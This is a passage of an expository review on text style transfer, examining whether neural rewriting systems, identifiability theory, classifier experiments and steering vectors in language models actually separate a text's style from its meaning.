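The system must therefore remove the source style somewhere between the encoding and the output, but it can do so gradually, as the decoder writes each word. It might copy "the nurse", change "did not" to "didn't" and copy "say", without ever forming a style-free representation of the whole sentence's content. The finished sentence isn't such a representation either, because it is in the new style.

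*Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (2019) repeatedly edits a single encoding that mixes content and attribute. Methods that control an attribute without separating it from content had become common enough for a survey, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), to give them their own category.

The decoder might still separate content from style, and tests on the encoding wouldn't detect this. The success of these systems shows that rewriting doesn't require a style-free encoding, but not that the network as a whole works without separating the two.

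### Making the text neutral first

Another family of methods removes much of the style by rewriting the source in plainer language before adding the new style. *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2018) relies on earlier evidence that translation keeps the meaning of a text but blurs the traits of its author. (Here "back-translation" means translating into another language and back, not Subramanian's training exercise.) The system translates an English sentence into French and passes the French to the encoder of a French-to-English translator. A separate decoder for each style then generates English from that encoding.

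Prabhumoye and colleagues compared their system with Shen's on three attributes. Theirs made political comments sound like the other party's 88.0% of the time, against 75.8% for Shen's, and changed sentiment 87.2% of the time, against 80.4%. It was slightly worse at changing the author's apparent gender. Judges who compared how well the two systems kept the meaning preferred Prabhumoye's for gender (43% to 15%) and politics (40% to 15%), but Shen's for sentiment (36% to 23%). Prabhumoye and colleagues comment that separating a sentence's sentiment from what it asserts is hard, and perhaps impossible.

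Even in the political results, the meaning can change a lot. In the main example, a comment thanking a Democratic congressman becomes "i'm praying for you sir" in Republican style.

Krishna and colleagues removed the translator and used paraphrase alone. Their system, STRAP, works in three steps:

1. A paraphraser f_para rewrites every sentence in a collection, such as Shakespeare's plays, in more ordinary language.
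2. A second model f_inv learns to turn the paraphrases back into the originals.
3. To restyle a new sentence x, the system computes f_inv(f_para(x)), using the f_inv of the target style.

Both models are versions of GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. The paraphraser has to change much of a sentence's wording to remove its style, so the researchers trained it on unusually free paraphrases. They started with 50 million sentence pairs and kept 75,000, discarding pairs that shared too many words, put the shared words in too similar an order, or differed in meaning.

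They also changed how to score the results. Only five of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed combined style, meaning and fluency into a single score, and some of those averaged each measure over all sentences before combining them. A program that either copied the source or returned a random sentence in the target style could slightly beat real systems on such a score. Krishna and colleagues instead multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, so a sentence in the wrong style counts as zero however well it keeps the meaning. These are the results for formal and informal English:

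| | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 20.0 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 83.8 |

STRAP changed the style less often than Subramanian's system but kept far more of the meaning. Some of its advantage in fluency probably comes from using GPT-2, which was already pretrained, whereas Subramanian and colleagues trained their network from scratch. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing first.

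Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, returned to translation with much larger models and more data. They trained translation models on about 241 million English–Chinese and 1.13 billion German–English sentence pairs. They then sent texts in the target style through Chinese and German and back into English, which produced a blander version of every sentence. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to turn the bland versions back into the originals. They put a new source text through the same round trip before the model restyles it.

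They also tested the trained model on source texts that had not been through the round trip. The table gives the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style, followed by the BLEU score against human rewrites.

| Target style | Llama with five examples in the prompt | Trained model, with round trip | Trained model, without round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical | 39.6%, 9.6 | 76.3%, 13.8 | 67.1%, 14.6 |
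| Shakespeare | 77.1%, 12.8 | 84.2%, 17.4 | 73.1%, 18.7 |
| Formal | 52.1%, 19.3 | 61.2%, 24.2 | 55.6%, 26.6 |
| Non-toxic | 79.2%, 21.4 | 91.2%, 19.9 | 90.2%, 20.2 |

The last two columns are the most informative because they come from the same model. The round trip improved the style in the first three cases, and the difference in the fourth is too small to interpret from a single run. But it lowered BLEU in all four. Liu and Koehn attribute this to some drift in meaning during translation. BLEU also rewards copying, so we can't tell how much of the drop reflects lost meaning.

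The model also worked fairly well on source texts that still had their original style, so the neutral stage helps but is often unnecessary after training.

### Is a neutral text a separate representation of content?

Defenders of separation can reasonably reply that translating or paraphrasing a text first already removes style. On this view, STRAP and the round-trip method do separate style from content, but in the intermediate sentence instead of in a vector. Krishna and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of the vectors that a style classifier gave to sentences in 11 styles, from James Joyce to tweets, and to their paraphrases. The original sentences formed distinct clusters, but the paraphrases did not.

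If every version of a sentence produced exactly the same neutral text, that text would identify the content and reveal nothing about the source's style. In the notation x = f(c, s), the system would go from f(c, s₁) to f(c, s₀) to f(c, s₂), where s₀ is the neutral text's own style and is the same for every source. This would separate style from content in a useful sense, even though neither step produces c alone.

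Real paraphrasers and translators only approximate this. A blander sentence can still contain traces of its source, and the clusters are not a strong test for them, because a classifier trained to recognize Joyce in the original may miss what remains of his style in a paraphrase. Following Elazar and Goldberg, a better test would be to train a fresh classifier on the neutral texts themselves. Researchers could also take parallel text, such as several translations of the Bible, and check whether different versions of a verse become the same sentence.

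The neutral text can also lose content. If a round trip turned the nurse sentence into "The nurse said that not every patient had left", the second model would receive a sentence with a neutral style but the wrong meaning, and it could not recover the original meaning.

More importantly, the designers of these systems chose to include the neutral stage, just as Gatys and colleagues chose the Gram matrix, so its presence is little evidence of how the networks work internally. The paraphraser itself rewrites text from any style into a bland one, so we still have to ask whether it separates style from content internally.

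The failures of the earlier systems leave that question open for today's large language models. Most of the encoders in the recovery tests were recurrent networks with one or two layers, trained only on tweets or restaurant reviews. Style and content often go together in that data, so a network gains little by representing them separately. A large pretrained model has been trained on news reports, textbooks and forum posts that state the same facts, which gives it more opportunity to learn what the versions share.

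Some evidence suggests that this kind of overlap matters. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to recognise the style of different Bible translations. They varied how much content the styles shared, from none to all of it. With little overlap, the classifiers relied on content and did worse when the researchers removed those cues. With more overlap, content became harder to recover from the classifiers' internal states, and it faded gradually during training. A pretrained network can therefore learn to represent style with less content mixed in when the styles in its training data share more content. But these networks were trained only to classify style, which doesn't require them to keep all the content needed to rewrite a text.

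## Whether style and meaning can be told apart in text

For years, researchers treated rewriting "the soup was delicious" as "the soup was awful" as a case of style transfer, even though it changes the meaning.

Linguists generally use "style" to mean the way an author describes events, objects and ideas. *Text Style Transfer* explains that in rewriting research, the word usually means whatever attribute a collection of texts is labeled for, such as sentiment when the labels are "positive" and "negative". Troiano and colleagues add that a few distinctive words usually reveal sentiment, so a system can often succeed just by swapping them. A 2024 overview, also titled *Text Style Transfer*, notes that some tasks assume each word carries either style or content, never both. "Delicious" is a counterexample because it both expresses approval and describes taste.

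Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, argue that treating sentiment as style can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that a text is x = f(c, s), with content c and style s, and that content determines sentiment, so that s = h(c). If c is "the soup tasted good", then s is positive, and no text has that c with a negative s. A system can only write a negative review by changing c, but the task requires c to stay the same. They would rather treat style as a separate coordinate alongside meaning, so that transfer changes a text's position on that coordinate and nothing else.

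The contradiction arises only if content completely determines sentiment, and it doesn't always. "The chef was generous with the salt" and "the chef was heavy-handed with the salt" could describe the same soup. Whether they mean the same thing depends on whether a writer's attitude is part of a sentence's meaning, which critics and philosophers were debating long before neural style transfer existed.

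### Whether two wordings can say the same thing

Style transfer assumes that an author can say one thing in several ways. In *The Status of Style* (1975), the philosopher Nelson Goodman describes a version of this idea, that style depends on an artist's conscious choice among alternatives, as the "received opinion". Everyday cases support the assumption. For example, "The nurse did not say" and "the nurse didn't say" are true in the same circumstances, and a hospital would treat them as the same report.

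The critic Cleanth Brooks, in *The Heresy of Paraphrase* (1947), rejects the idea that style and meaning can be told apart in poetry. He describes a poem's structure as one of "meanings, evaluations, and interpretations", in which connotations and attitudes balance one another. In a passage quoted in Shmoop's *Cleanth Brooks Quotes*, he compares "So wore the night" with "Thus night passed". He argues that the two phrases share only "the lowest common denominator of both", not the full meaning of either. For instance, "wore" suggests a slower and more tiring night than "passed" does.

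Brooks accepts that the two phrases share something, and objects to treating the shared part as the whole meaning. So the dispute is partly about how much of a text's meaning should count as content. We can think of "content" as a rule for deciding which texts say the same thing:

- Under the strictest rule, no two wordings match, and style transfer is impossible by definition.
- Under a rule that compares only topics, the two soup reviews match, and so do the nurse sentence and the faulty rewrite that moves its negation.
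- A rule that compares the circumstances in which sentences are true falls in between. It matches the nurse sentence with its casual version but keeps the two soup reviews apart.

The last rule suits most practical rewriting, but it counts the difference between "wore" and "passed" as style, even though the two words convey different things. A system that separated style from content perfectly under this rule would still class some of what Brooks calls meaning as style.

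Goodman's position poses a bigger problem for style transfer. He had argued elsewhere that no two terms have exactly the same meaning, but he still accepted that style exists and held that some of its features belong to what a writer says. If a reporter always gives exact times and distances, those details are part of each report's content, and the habit of giving them is part of the reporter's style. To imitate this reporter, a system would have to add facts that the source text doesn't contain. Kim and Jurgens's instruction to give minimal supporting explanation is the reverse case, since a system following it may have to leave out content that the source contains.

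### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Even if we settle on a rule for what counts as content, a network trained only on text, with no labels for style or content, can't discover the division without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

A simple case shows why. Let c and s be independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

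u = (c + s)/√2
v = (c − s)/√2

Both u and v have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because c and s follow bell curves, u and v do too, and they are also independent. We can recover the original pair as c = (u + v)/√2 and s = (u − v)/√2. So for any process that produces texts from c and s, there is another that produces the same texts, equally often, from u and v. But changing u changes both content and style. Someone who sees only the texts has no reason to prefer the pair (c, s) to the pair (u, v).

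Locatello and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond bell curves. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many scrambled versions fit the data equally well. They expect a similar result when the factors are not independent.

The theorem applies to a learner with only unlabelled data and no bias towards one kind of solution. Real texts have structure, and a network's design and training may favour solutions that match it. Language models could therefore still have separate representations of style and content, but the theorem implies that the statistics of the text alone can't explain them.

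Locatello and colleagues tested how much such biases help in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors. These were small image models, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. But anyone who looks for separate representations of style and meaning in a language model could face the same problem if they have no independent way to check what they find.

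### What pairs of texts can add

Pairs with the same content in different styles provide some of the missing information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a network can recover content from pairs x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃). One way is to train an encoder g to minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how widely they spread out. If the code contained style, it would differ between the two versions and increase the first term. Giving every text the same code would reduce the first term to zero, but the entropy would then be as low as possible. The best code keeps everything the two versions share and nothing else.

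The proof needs several assumptions:

- The two versions have exactly the same content.
- Content and style vary continuously, like positions on a scale.
- The function f is smooth and invertible.
- Every aspect of style has some chance of changing, including by very small amounts.
- The researcher knows how many dimensions the content has.

The resulting code is ĉ = h(c), where h is some invertible function. The code contains all the information about content, but h may mix the parts of the content in any reversible way. For example, the code could blend who spoke with who left. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that content has reusable parts. It also doesn't guarantee that the network can recover style.

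In simulations that met these conditions, the code predicted content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98). It barely predicted style when nothing linked the two factors (R² of 0.07), but predicted it well when style depended on content (R² of 0.80). This complicates the results on adversarial encoders, where newly trained classifiers recovered style from encodings that were meant to exclude it. Those classifiers may have relied partly on content that predicts style, as mention of a death predicts a solemn tone.

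The same researchers found a different problem when they changed images in realistic ways. Each image showed one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a dragon, and no change ever turned one object into another, so the object should have counted as content. When the pairs differed by small crops and colour distortion, a classifier could identify the object from the code every time. When they differed by small crops alone, the classifier scored 0.14, about the same as guessing, although the code still recorded the background colour almost perfectly. The encoder seems to have relied on the background colour, which was an easier way to match the two versions.

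Two translations of a Bible verse usually mention the same people, so an encoder could match them by names alone, without representing who did what to whom.

Real paraphrases also fit the theorem's assumptions badly. Much of content isn't continuous. In the nurse sentence, for example, the negation applies either to "say" or to "every patient", with nothing in between. The same sentence can be sincere or sarcastic, so f isn't invertible. Replacing one translation with another changes vocabulary, grammar and sentence length together, and not by small amounts. Paraphrasers make mistakes, so the content may change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate some of their assumptions, including continuity. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) avoids the continuity assumption by modelling text with discrete concepts that can depend on one another, but it aims to recover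 individual concepts from a language model's states, not to split content from style.

Pairs can still be useful when these assumptions fail. The theorem just can't guarantee that what an encoder learns from them is content.

### Replacing pairs with other assumptions

Good pairs are scarce, so some researchers rely on assumptions about how content and style affect a text. In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) allow style to depend on content, because a happy reviewer calls food "tasty" but a film "thrilling". They assume that style influences fewer parts of the text than content does. Tense, for example, mainly affects the verbs. They prove that, under this assumption, a model can recover both content and style if their influences don't overlap completely and some technical conditions hold.

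This assumption is reasonable for tense but doubtful for the nurse sentence, whose casual version changes far more words than the faulty rewrite does. Yan and colleagues also define content as the main topic, such as ordering a steak, and style as the details around it, such as whether the steak was delicious. Their theorem therefore separates a review's topic from details that include the reviewer's opinion, which is easier than separating everything the review says from how it says it.

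In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead require small changes in content and small changes in style to move the data in perpendicular directions. This excludes the toy state (c, c + s), where changing c moves the state in the direction (1, 1) and changing s moves it in the direction (0, 1), only 45 degrees away. Timilsina and colleagues prove that when the directions are not perpendicular, their method can still recover content, but the learned style may contain traces of content.

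Their model also assumes that the mix of content is the same in every style. Ordinary collections of text rarely satisfy this assumption, because people write about different things in formal and casual settings.

### A classifier that learned content instead of style

Liu and colleagues used Bible translations to measure how much damage such a mismatch can do. They defined the overlap in content between styles as

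α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here C is the passage and S is the translation it comes from. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before we know the passage, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty the passage removes. α is 0 if every passage appears in only one translation, since the passage then identifies the translation, and 1 if every passage appears in all of them, since the passage then removes no uncertainty.

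Suppose there are two translations with ten passages each, of which four are the same in both. That makes 20 texts:

| | Texts | Uncertainty about the translation once we know the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in both translations | 8 | 1 bit |
| Passages in only one | 12 | 0 bits |

Before we know the passage, the uncertainty is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Once we know it, the uncertainty averages (8 × 1 + 12 × 0)/20 = 0.4 bits, so knowing the passage removes 0.6 bits. This gives α = 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4, which is also the share of each translation's passages that appear in both.

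Liu and colleagues divided the Bible into passages of five consecutive verses. They left out translations that were easy to identify, for example by very archaic language, and translations that were nearly identical to another. They trained RoBERTa classifiers to tell the American Standard Version from the Darby translation at six levels of overlap, and tested every classifier at every level. The table shows the accuracy of four of these classifiers. Guessing would give 50%.

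| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

The classifier in the top row looks best of the four when tested on data like its training data, but it does little better than guessing when content no longer predicts the translation. The classifier trained on fully shared content scored between 86% and 89% at all six levels.

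No passage appeared in both the training and test sets, so the top classifier can't have succeeded by memorising passages. A likely explanation for its success is that Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, so that each translation supplied different stretches of the Bible, with different people and events. The classifier could have learned those subjects.

With five translations, the equivalent classifier's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 52.1%, while guessing would give 20%. It had therefore also learned a fair amount about style, but much less than its original score suggested.

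Liu and colleagues also tested how much content the classifiers' internal states contained. They took the 256 numbers that each classifier computes just before its prediction and trained a linear map for each of two translations, so that the two versions of a passage would end up close together. They then matched passages in one translation to their nearest neighbours in the other. The matches were correct more than 70% of the time with classifiers trained on unshared content, but less than 10% of the time with those trained on fully shared content.

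The results also held for two translations the classifiers had never seen. But this probe tests only whether the exact passage can be recovered. A state that encoded the presence of a battle in the text, but not which battle, would score poorly despite containing some content. The low scores show that the classifiers discarded much of the detail, but they don't show that the states represent only style.

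### Headlines with the wrong kind of style

Networks designed to represent style with little content can still encode content. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, tested two existing style embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture a text's style. Their sentences described either food or drink in either positive or negative words, with topic and sentiment chosen independently. From both embeddings, classifiers perfectly identified sentiment, which the embeddings treat as style. They also distinguished food from drink 97% of the time with one embedding and 96% with the other.

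Wibisono and Wang needed a cleaner separation because they wanted to find which features of a text affect an outcome, such as how a course description affects enrolment, and change them without changing the subject. Their method starts with a text's embedding x and splits it into a content code ĉ(x) and a style code ŝ(x). A decoder d puts the codes back together, and training reduces three losses:

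reconstruction: ‖d(ĉ(x), ŝ(x)) − x‖²
content: ‖ĉ(x) − ĉ(x′)‖², where x and x′ have the same content
style: ‖ŝ(x) − ŝ(x″)‖², where x and x″ have the same style

They prove that if each loss averages zero, each code contains all the information about its own factor and none about the other. This result doesn't require continuous factors, so it suits language better than von Kügelgen's. However, it requires content and style to be statistically independent, and it requires correct pairs of both kinds.

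With simple sentences such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious", the method separated content from style almost perfectly. The content code correctly predicted whether a sentence was about food or drink every time but predicted its sentiment only 53% of the time, while the style code predicted sentiment every time but food or drink only 52% of the time.

News headlines were much harder. Wibisono and Wang collected 20,000 of them and prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write two versions of each, one with the same content in a different style and one with the same style but different content. For the second, they instructed the model to keep the "grammatical skeleton" and make the headline about university. For example, "Analysis: Ukraine war forces United Arab Emirates to hedge" became "Analysis: Rising tuition costs forces Canadian students to hedge".

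The decoder reconstructed the original embeddings well, but the codes did not cleanly separate content from style. The style code mostly captured grammatical structure, as the prompt had asked, and not the broader choices that Wibisono and Wang wanted to study. The rewrites also lost content. When they rewrote a headline about a court finding that New York Democrats had gerrymandered district boundaries, using the style of one that began "Togo: How AI Helped", the result was "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City." It copies the opening place name and colon but leaves out the court and the gerrymandering.

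Some of the same-content pairs also differed in meaning. In one original headline, Whoopi Goldberg told "racist fantasy fans" to get a job, but the supposed paraphrase addressed "Fans of Racist Fantasy", which makes the fantasy racist rather than the fans. Training on such a pair teaches the encoder to ignore a difference that a content code should preserve.

A further experiment, with one-sentence restaurant reviews, had better results. This time sentiment counted as content, so the same-style pairs had opposite sentiments. Wibisono and Wang rewrote ten reviews in 100 styles each. For nine, the rewrites' average sentiment stayed on the same side of neutral as the original. The rewrites of the tenth, a complaint about over-salted chicken, were positive on average.

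### What a claim to have found style must show

In Wibisono and Wang's experiments, sentiment counted as style in the food and drink sentences and as content in the restaurant reviews. Both times, the method largely learned the distinction set by the example pairs. This shows that a network can learn a consistent distinction from examples, but not that the distinction is inherent in language. A claim that a network represents "style" is incomplete unless it specifies which changes counted as style in training or testing.

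The researcher's choices matter even when the network has never seen such pairs. Someone who looks for formality inside a general language model still has to choose formal and casual texts to compare. If those texts also differ in subject, the search may find the difference in subject instead. The Bible experiment provides a good test for this, in which the researcher uses the same content in every style and checks whether the score drops.

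The same problem affects evaluations of rewriting systems, because many use a classifier to decide whether a rewrite has the target style. If the classifier relies on subject matter, a system can improve its score by changing the subject. Prabhumoye and colleagues' Republican version of the thank-you to a congressman may have scored higher for this reason.

For some styles, a fully parallel test is impossible. If a reporter's style includes giving exact times, removing them loses some of the style, while adding them to someone else's report changes its content.

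## Whether language models hold style and meaning in separate internal parts

A researcher who has chosen some formal and casual texts can look for the difference inside a language model by simple subtraction. The researcher runs both sets through the model, averages the hidden states of each set at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h for formal texts) − mean(h for casual texts)

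This difference is a steering vector. While the model writes something new, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its hidden states at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the text towards the casual end. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

To show that the edit changes only the style, researchers also have to check that the output still means the same thing. Most studies of style steering skip this check or use a much weaker one.

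### What else a steering vector changes

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small model derived from Meta's LLaMA. From the third layer onwards, a classifier using the model's hidden states ranked a positive restaurant review above a negative one at least 97% of the time. Adding vectors at layers 18 to 20 also made the model's answers more positive, angrier or more Shakespearean.

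Examples from Konen and colleagues suggest that changing the style of a model's output also changed its content. When they added a "positive" vector made from restaurant reviews and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. They attribute this to the reviews, which carry a bias towards food as well as a sentiment.

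Both the positive and the negative reviews are about restaurants, so the subtraction should cancel much of what they share. But satisfied customers may write more about the food, and dissatisfied ones more about the service. Suppose one number in the hidden state tracks talk of food and another tracks approval, with these averages:

positive reviews: (0.8, 1)
negative reviews: (0.5, −1)

The steering vector is then (0.3, 2). It mostly adds approval, but it also adds some food content to every answer, and doubling α doubles both.

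They also made a Shakespearean vector from lines of Shakespeare and modern translations of the same lines, so the content on both sides was nearly identical. When they asked the steered model to define happiness, it still wrote about a soul that commends itself to the Lord. Uneven subject matter can't explain this result. The model probably associates archaic English with religion. If so, a vector can change the content of the output even when it was made from texts with nearly the same content.

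Konen and colleagues also found that steering had little effect on answers to factual questions, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*. The emotional tone of those answers hardly changed either, so the experiment doesn't show style changing while the facts stay fixed. Very strong steering made the text incoherent, and one character description ended in "sadly sadly sadly sadly".

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, repeated the method on a version of Llama 3 and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Moderate steering (α of about 0.15) strengthened the target emotions while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect varied by emotion, with steering strength accounting for 62% of the relevant variation in ratings for disgust but only 4% for surprise. These ratings are better evidence than a classifier's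 scores that steering changes the style readers perceive. However, they don't establish whether the content stayed the same, because a text can remain comprehensible while making different claims.

### Predicting a vector for one author

An individual's writing style is subtler than an emotion. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write abstracts in the style of particular computer scientists. They gave the model an outline of each paper, which fixed the abstract's content.

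They made steering vectors in two ways. To compute one directly, they had the model write plain abstracts of an author's papers, then subtracted the average hidden state for these abstracts from the average for the author's real ones. Both sets of abstracts describe the same papers, so their topics match. They also trained a second network to predict a vector from just three of the author's abstracts. They trained it to produce vectors that made the language model more likely to generate the author's real abstract of another paper.

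A classifier measured style by attributing each abstract to one of 203 authors. A second language model judged whether each generated abstract was better than the author's own.

| Method | Attributed to the right author | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | 31.0% | 97.9% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% |
| Computed vector | 34.5% | 94.3% |
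| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 89.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, with three abstracts in the prompt | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| The author's real abstracts | 53.2% | – |

The top row is high because the classifier also uses content, a shortcut also seen in the Bible experiments. The vectors improve on that row by only 3.5 or 4 percentage points, or seven or eight of the 203 abstracts. The predicted vectors gained somewhat more on 328 authors new to the system, raising accuracy from 22.9% to 28.4%. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may not be specific to each author, because a vector that made the prose more like human writing in general could also help.

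Steering didn't reduce the share of abstracts that matched the topic of their paper. But the judge checked only whether the abstract and the introduction seemed to come from the same paper, so an abstract that reversed the main result could pass. The study is modest evidence that steering can change an author's style, but it doesn't show whether the meaning survives.

### Why a direction need not be a separate part

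Popp and colleagues compared the computed and predicted vectors for the same author and found them almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05 (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 a right angle). Yet the two kinds of vector worked about equally well. If the model had a single part for style and steering worked by finding it, we would expect the two vectors to point in similar directions.

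A small example shows how perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on style. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and later layers calculate

formality = h₁ + h₂
content = h₁ − h₂

Here are three possible steering vectors:

| Vector added | Change in formality | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| (½, ½) | +1 | 0 |

The first two vectors are perpendicular and raise formality equally well, but they change the content in opposite ways. The third changes only the style. A researcher who measured only formality could not tell the three apart.

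There may also be no vector that changes style without changing content. Suppose later layers read a second aspect of content directly from h₂. An edit that leaves the first aspect alone must change h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, and an edit that leaves the second alone can't change h₂, so an edit that preserves both can't change either number. Qwen3-4B's hidden states have 2,560 numbers, which leaves much more room, but a language model may also represent a very large number of things about a text.

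A successful steering vector therefore shows that later layers respond to a push in that direction, but not that the direction is reserved for style or that the model uses it when it writes in that style without steering. The size of the push also matters. Popp and colleagues' vectors were between 18% and 36% as long as the hidden states they were added to. When the researchers added the computed vectors at all 36 layers instead of three, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2.5%, probably because the pushes accumulated and took the model far from any state it normally reaches.

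### Finding styles without labelled texts

All of these vectors start from texts that somebody has already sorted by style. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked instead at how a model's own answers to a single prompt vary:

1. They gave the model the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness to produce 30 different completions.
2. For each completion, they averaged the hidden states at the second-to-last layer, which gave 30 vectors.
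3. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the 30 vectors differed most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation.
4. They steered new completions both ways along each direction and had another language model name the difference in one word, such as "Formality".

To test whether these axes meant anything to people, the researchers asked eight annotators which style "sliders" they would like for each of 20 prompts. An axis counted as correct if its label was close enough in meaning to a slider that an annotator had requested. Precision is the share of axes that were correct.

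| Where the axes came from | Precision |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B | 72.8% |
| Text-only baseline | 38.4% |
| Hidden states of DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 35.3% |

The text-only baseline applied the same analysis to vectors that a separate sentence encoder produced from the finished completions. Its axes mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The comparison is good evidence that style is unusually prominent in Qwen's hidden states, since the method used no predefined list of styles. The exact percentages depend on how strictly we match the labels. In one run, precision was 62.5% with the usual rule and 25% when we required an exact match.

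Annotators also read texts from the two ends of each axis, and they rated the label mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time. So the axes can change style as well as reveal it, but Mallavarapu and Gu used a steering strength of 0.6 because text could become repetitive or ungrammatical beyond about 0.75.

But the labelling procedure could not have revealed a mixture of style and content. Its instructions asked for the most prominent stylistic difference and ruled out naming the subject matter, so an axis that mainly changed the content would still have received a style label. In the published example of the formality axis, the content changes too, since the texts at both ends announce the launch of a project but only the formal one calls it a groundbreaking triumph. The fact that the axes are perpendicular isn't evidence of separation either, because principal component analysis always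 produces perpendicular axes.

For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the leading axes mostly captured formatting and sentence structure. Mallavarapu and Gu call this "structural entanglement", but they also suggest the simpler possibility that style varies along later axes, which they didn't examine. DeepSeek's third axis, for example, could separate style cleanly. The low score shows that style isn't the main way DeepSeek's completions vary, but it doesn't show that style is inseparable from structure.

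### Removing content while learning a style

Another way to test for separation is to remove directions associated with content and see whether style survives. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* does this during fine-tuning. The researchers had a language model rewrite passages by each author as plain statements of what happens in them, then trained a LoRA addition, ΔW, on those statements.

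A weight matrix responds to some input directions more strongly than to others, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition ranks them. The researchers took the k directions to which ΔW responded most, put them in the columns of a matrix V, and treated them as content directions. They then trained a second addition on the authors' original prose, while deleting those directions from the hidden states entering selected attention layers:

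h′ = h − VVᵀh

This is the same deletion that damaged the toy state (c, c + s), but with k directions instead of one.

When the task was to identify the author, the edit raised a Llama model's accuracy from 67.3% to 80.4% on news articles by 50 authors and from 65.3% to 83.8% on posts by 50 bloggers. For imitation, the researchers gave each system a novelist to imitate and a description of what to write. The first column below shows how often classifiers recognised the intended novelist, and the second shows how well the passage followed the description. The last column shows BLEU, which here measures how much the passage's words and phrases overlap with the novelist's own text.

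| System | Style | Requested content | Overlap with the novelist's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the novelist's books | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Four of the six style classifiers were built with EDITORS, which might bias the results in its favour, but all six ranked the systems in the same order.

Another test varied k, the number of deleted directions. As k rose from 4 to 16, the requested-content score increased from 54.7 to 69.5 and overlap with the novelist's text fell from 29.4 to 25.1, while the style score hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that deleting the directions reduces one kind of content, the novelist's usual subjects, more than it reduces style.

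It also shows that these directions are not where the model stores content in general. If they were, deleting more of them should have made it harder for the model to write what the user asked for, but it became easier. The plain statements also have a style of their own, so some of the "content" directions may partly represent plainness. The method relies on style and content being partly separate, and its success makes that more plausible. But even the best setting lost far more of the requested content than GPT-4 did, so the study doesn't show style changing without content.

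### Neurons that respond to literary prose

Style might also be located in individual neurons, the single numbers inside a feed-forward network. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) ran Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and an imitation by GPT-4 through GPT-2 Medium. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 had significantly different average responses to the two texts. Several of the neurons that best distinguished the texts responded to short words or clause boundaries.

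Disabling 50 of these neurons raised the model's score for Melville's style from 0.793 to 0.997. The score should have fallen if the neurons produced that style. Enkhbayar concludes that a neuron can respond to a style when the model reads it without helping to produce that style when the model writes.

That general point is sound, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The score combined only short words, sentence length and commas, and the generated texts came from three prompts. The paper reports the largest difference between the two texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. When 83% of neurons distinguish two texts, the response of any one neuron is little evidence about style in particular.

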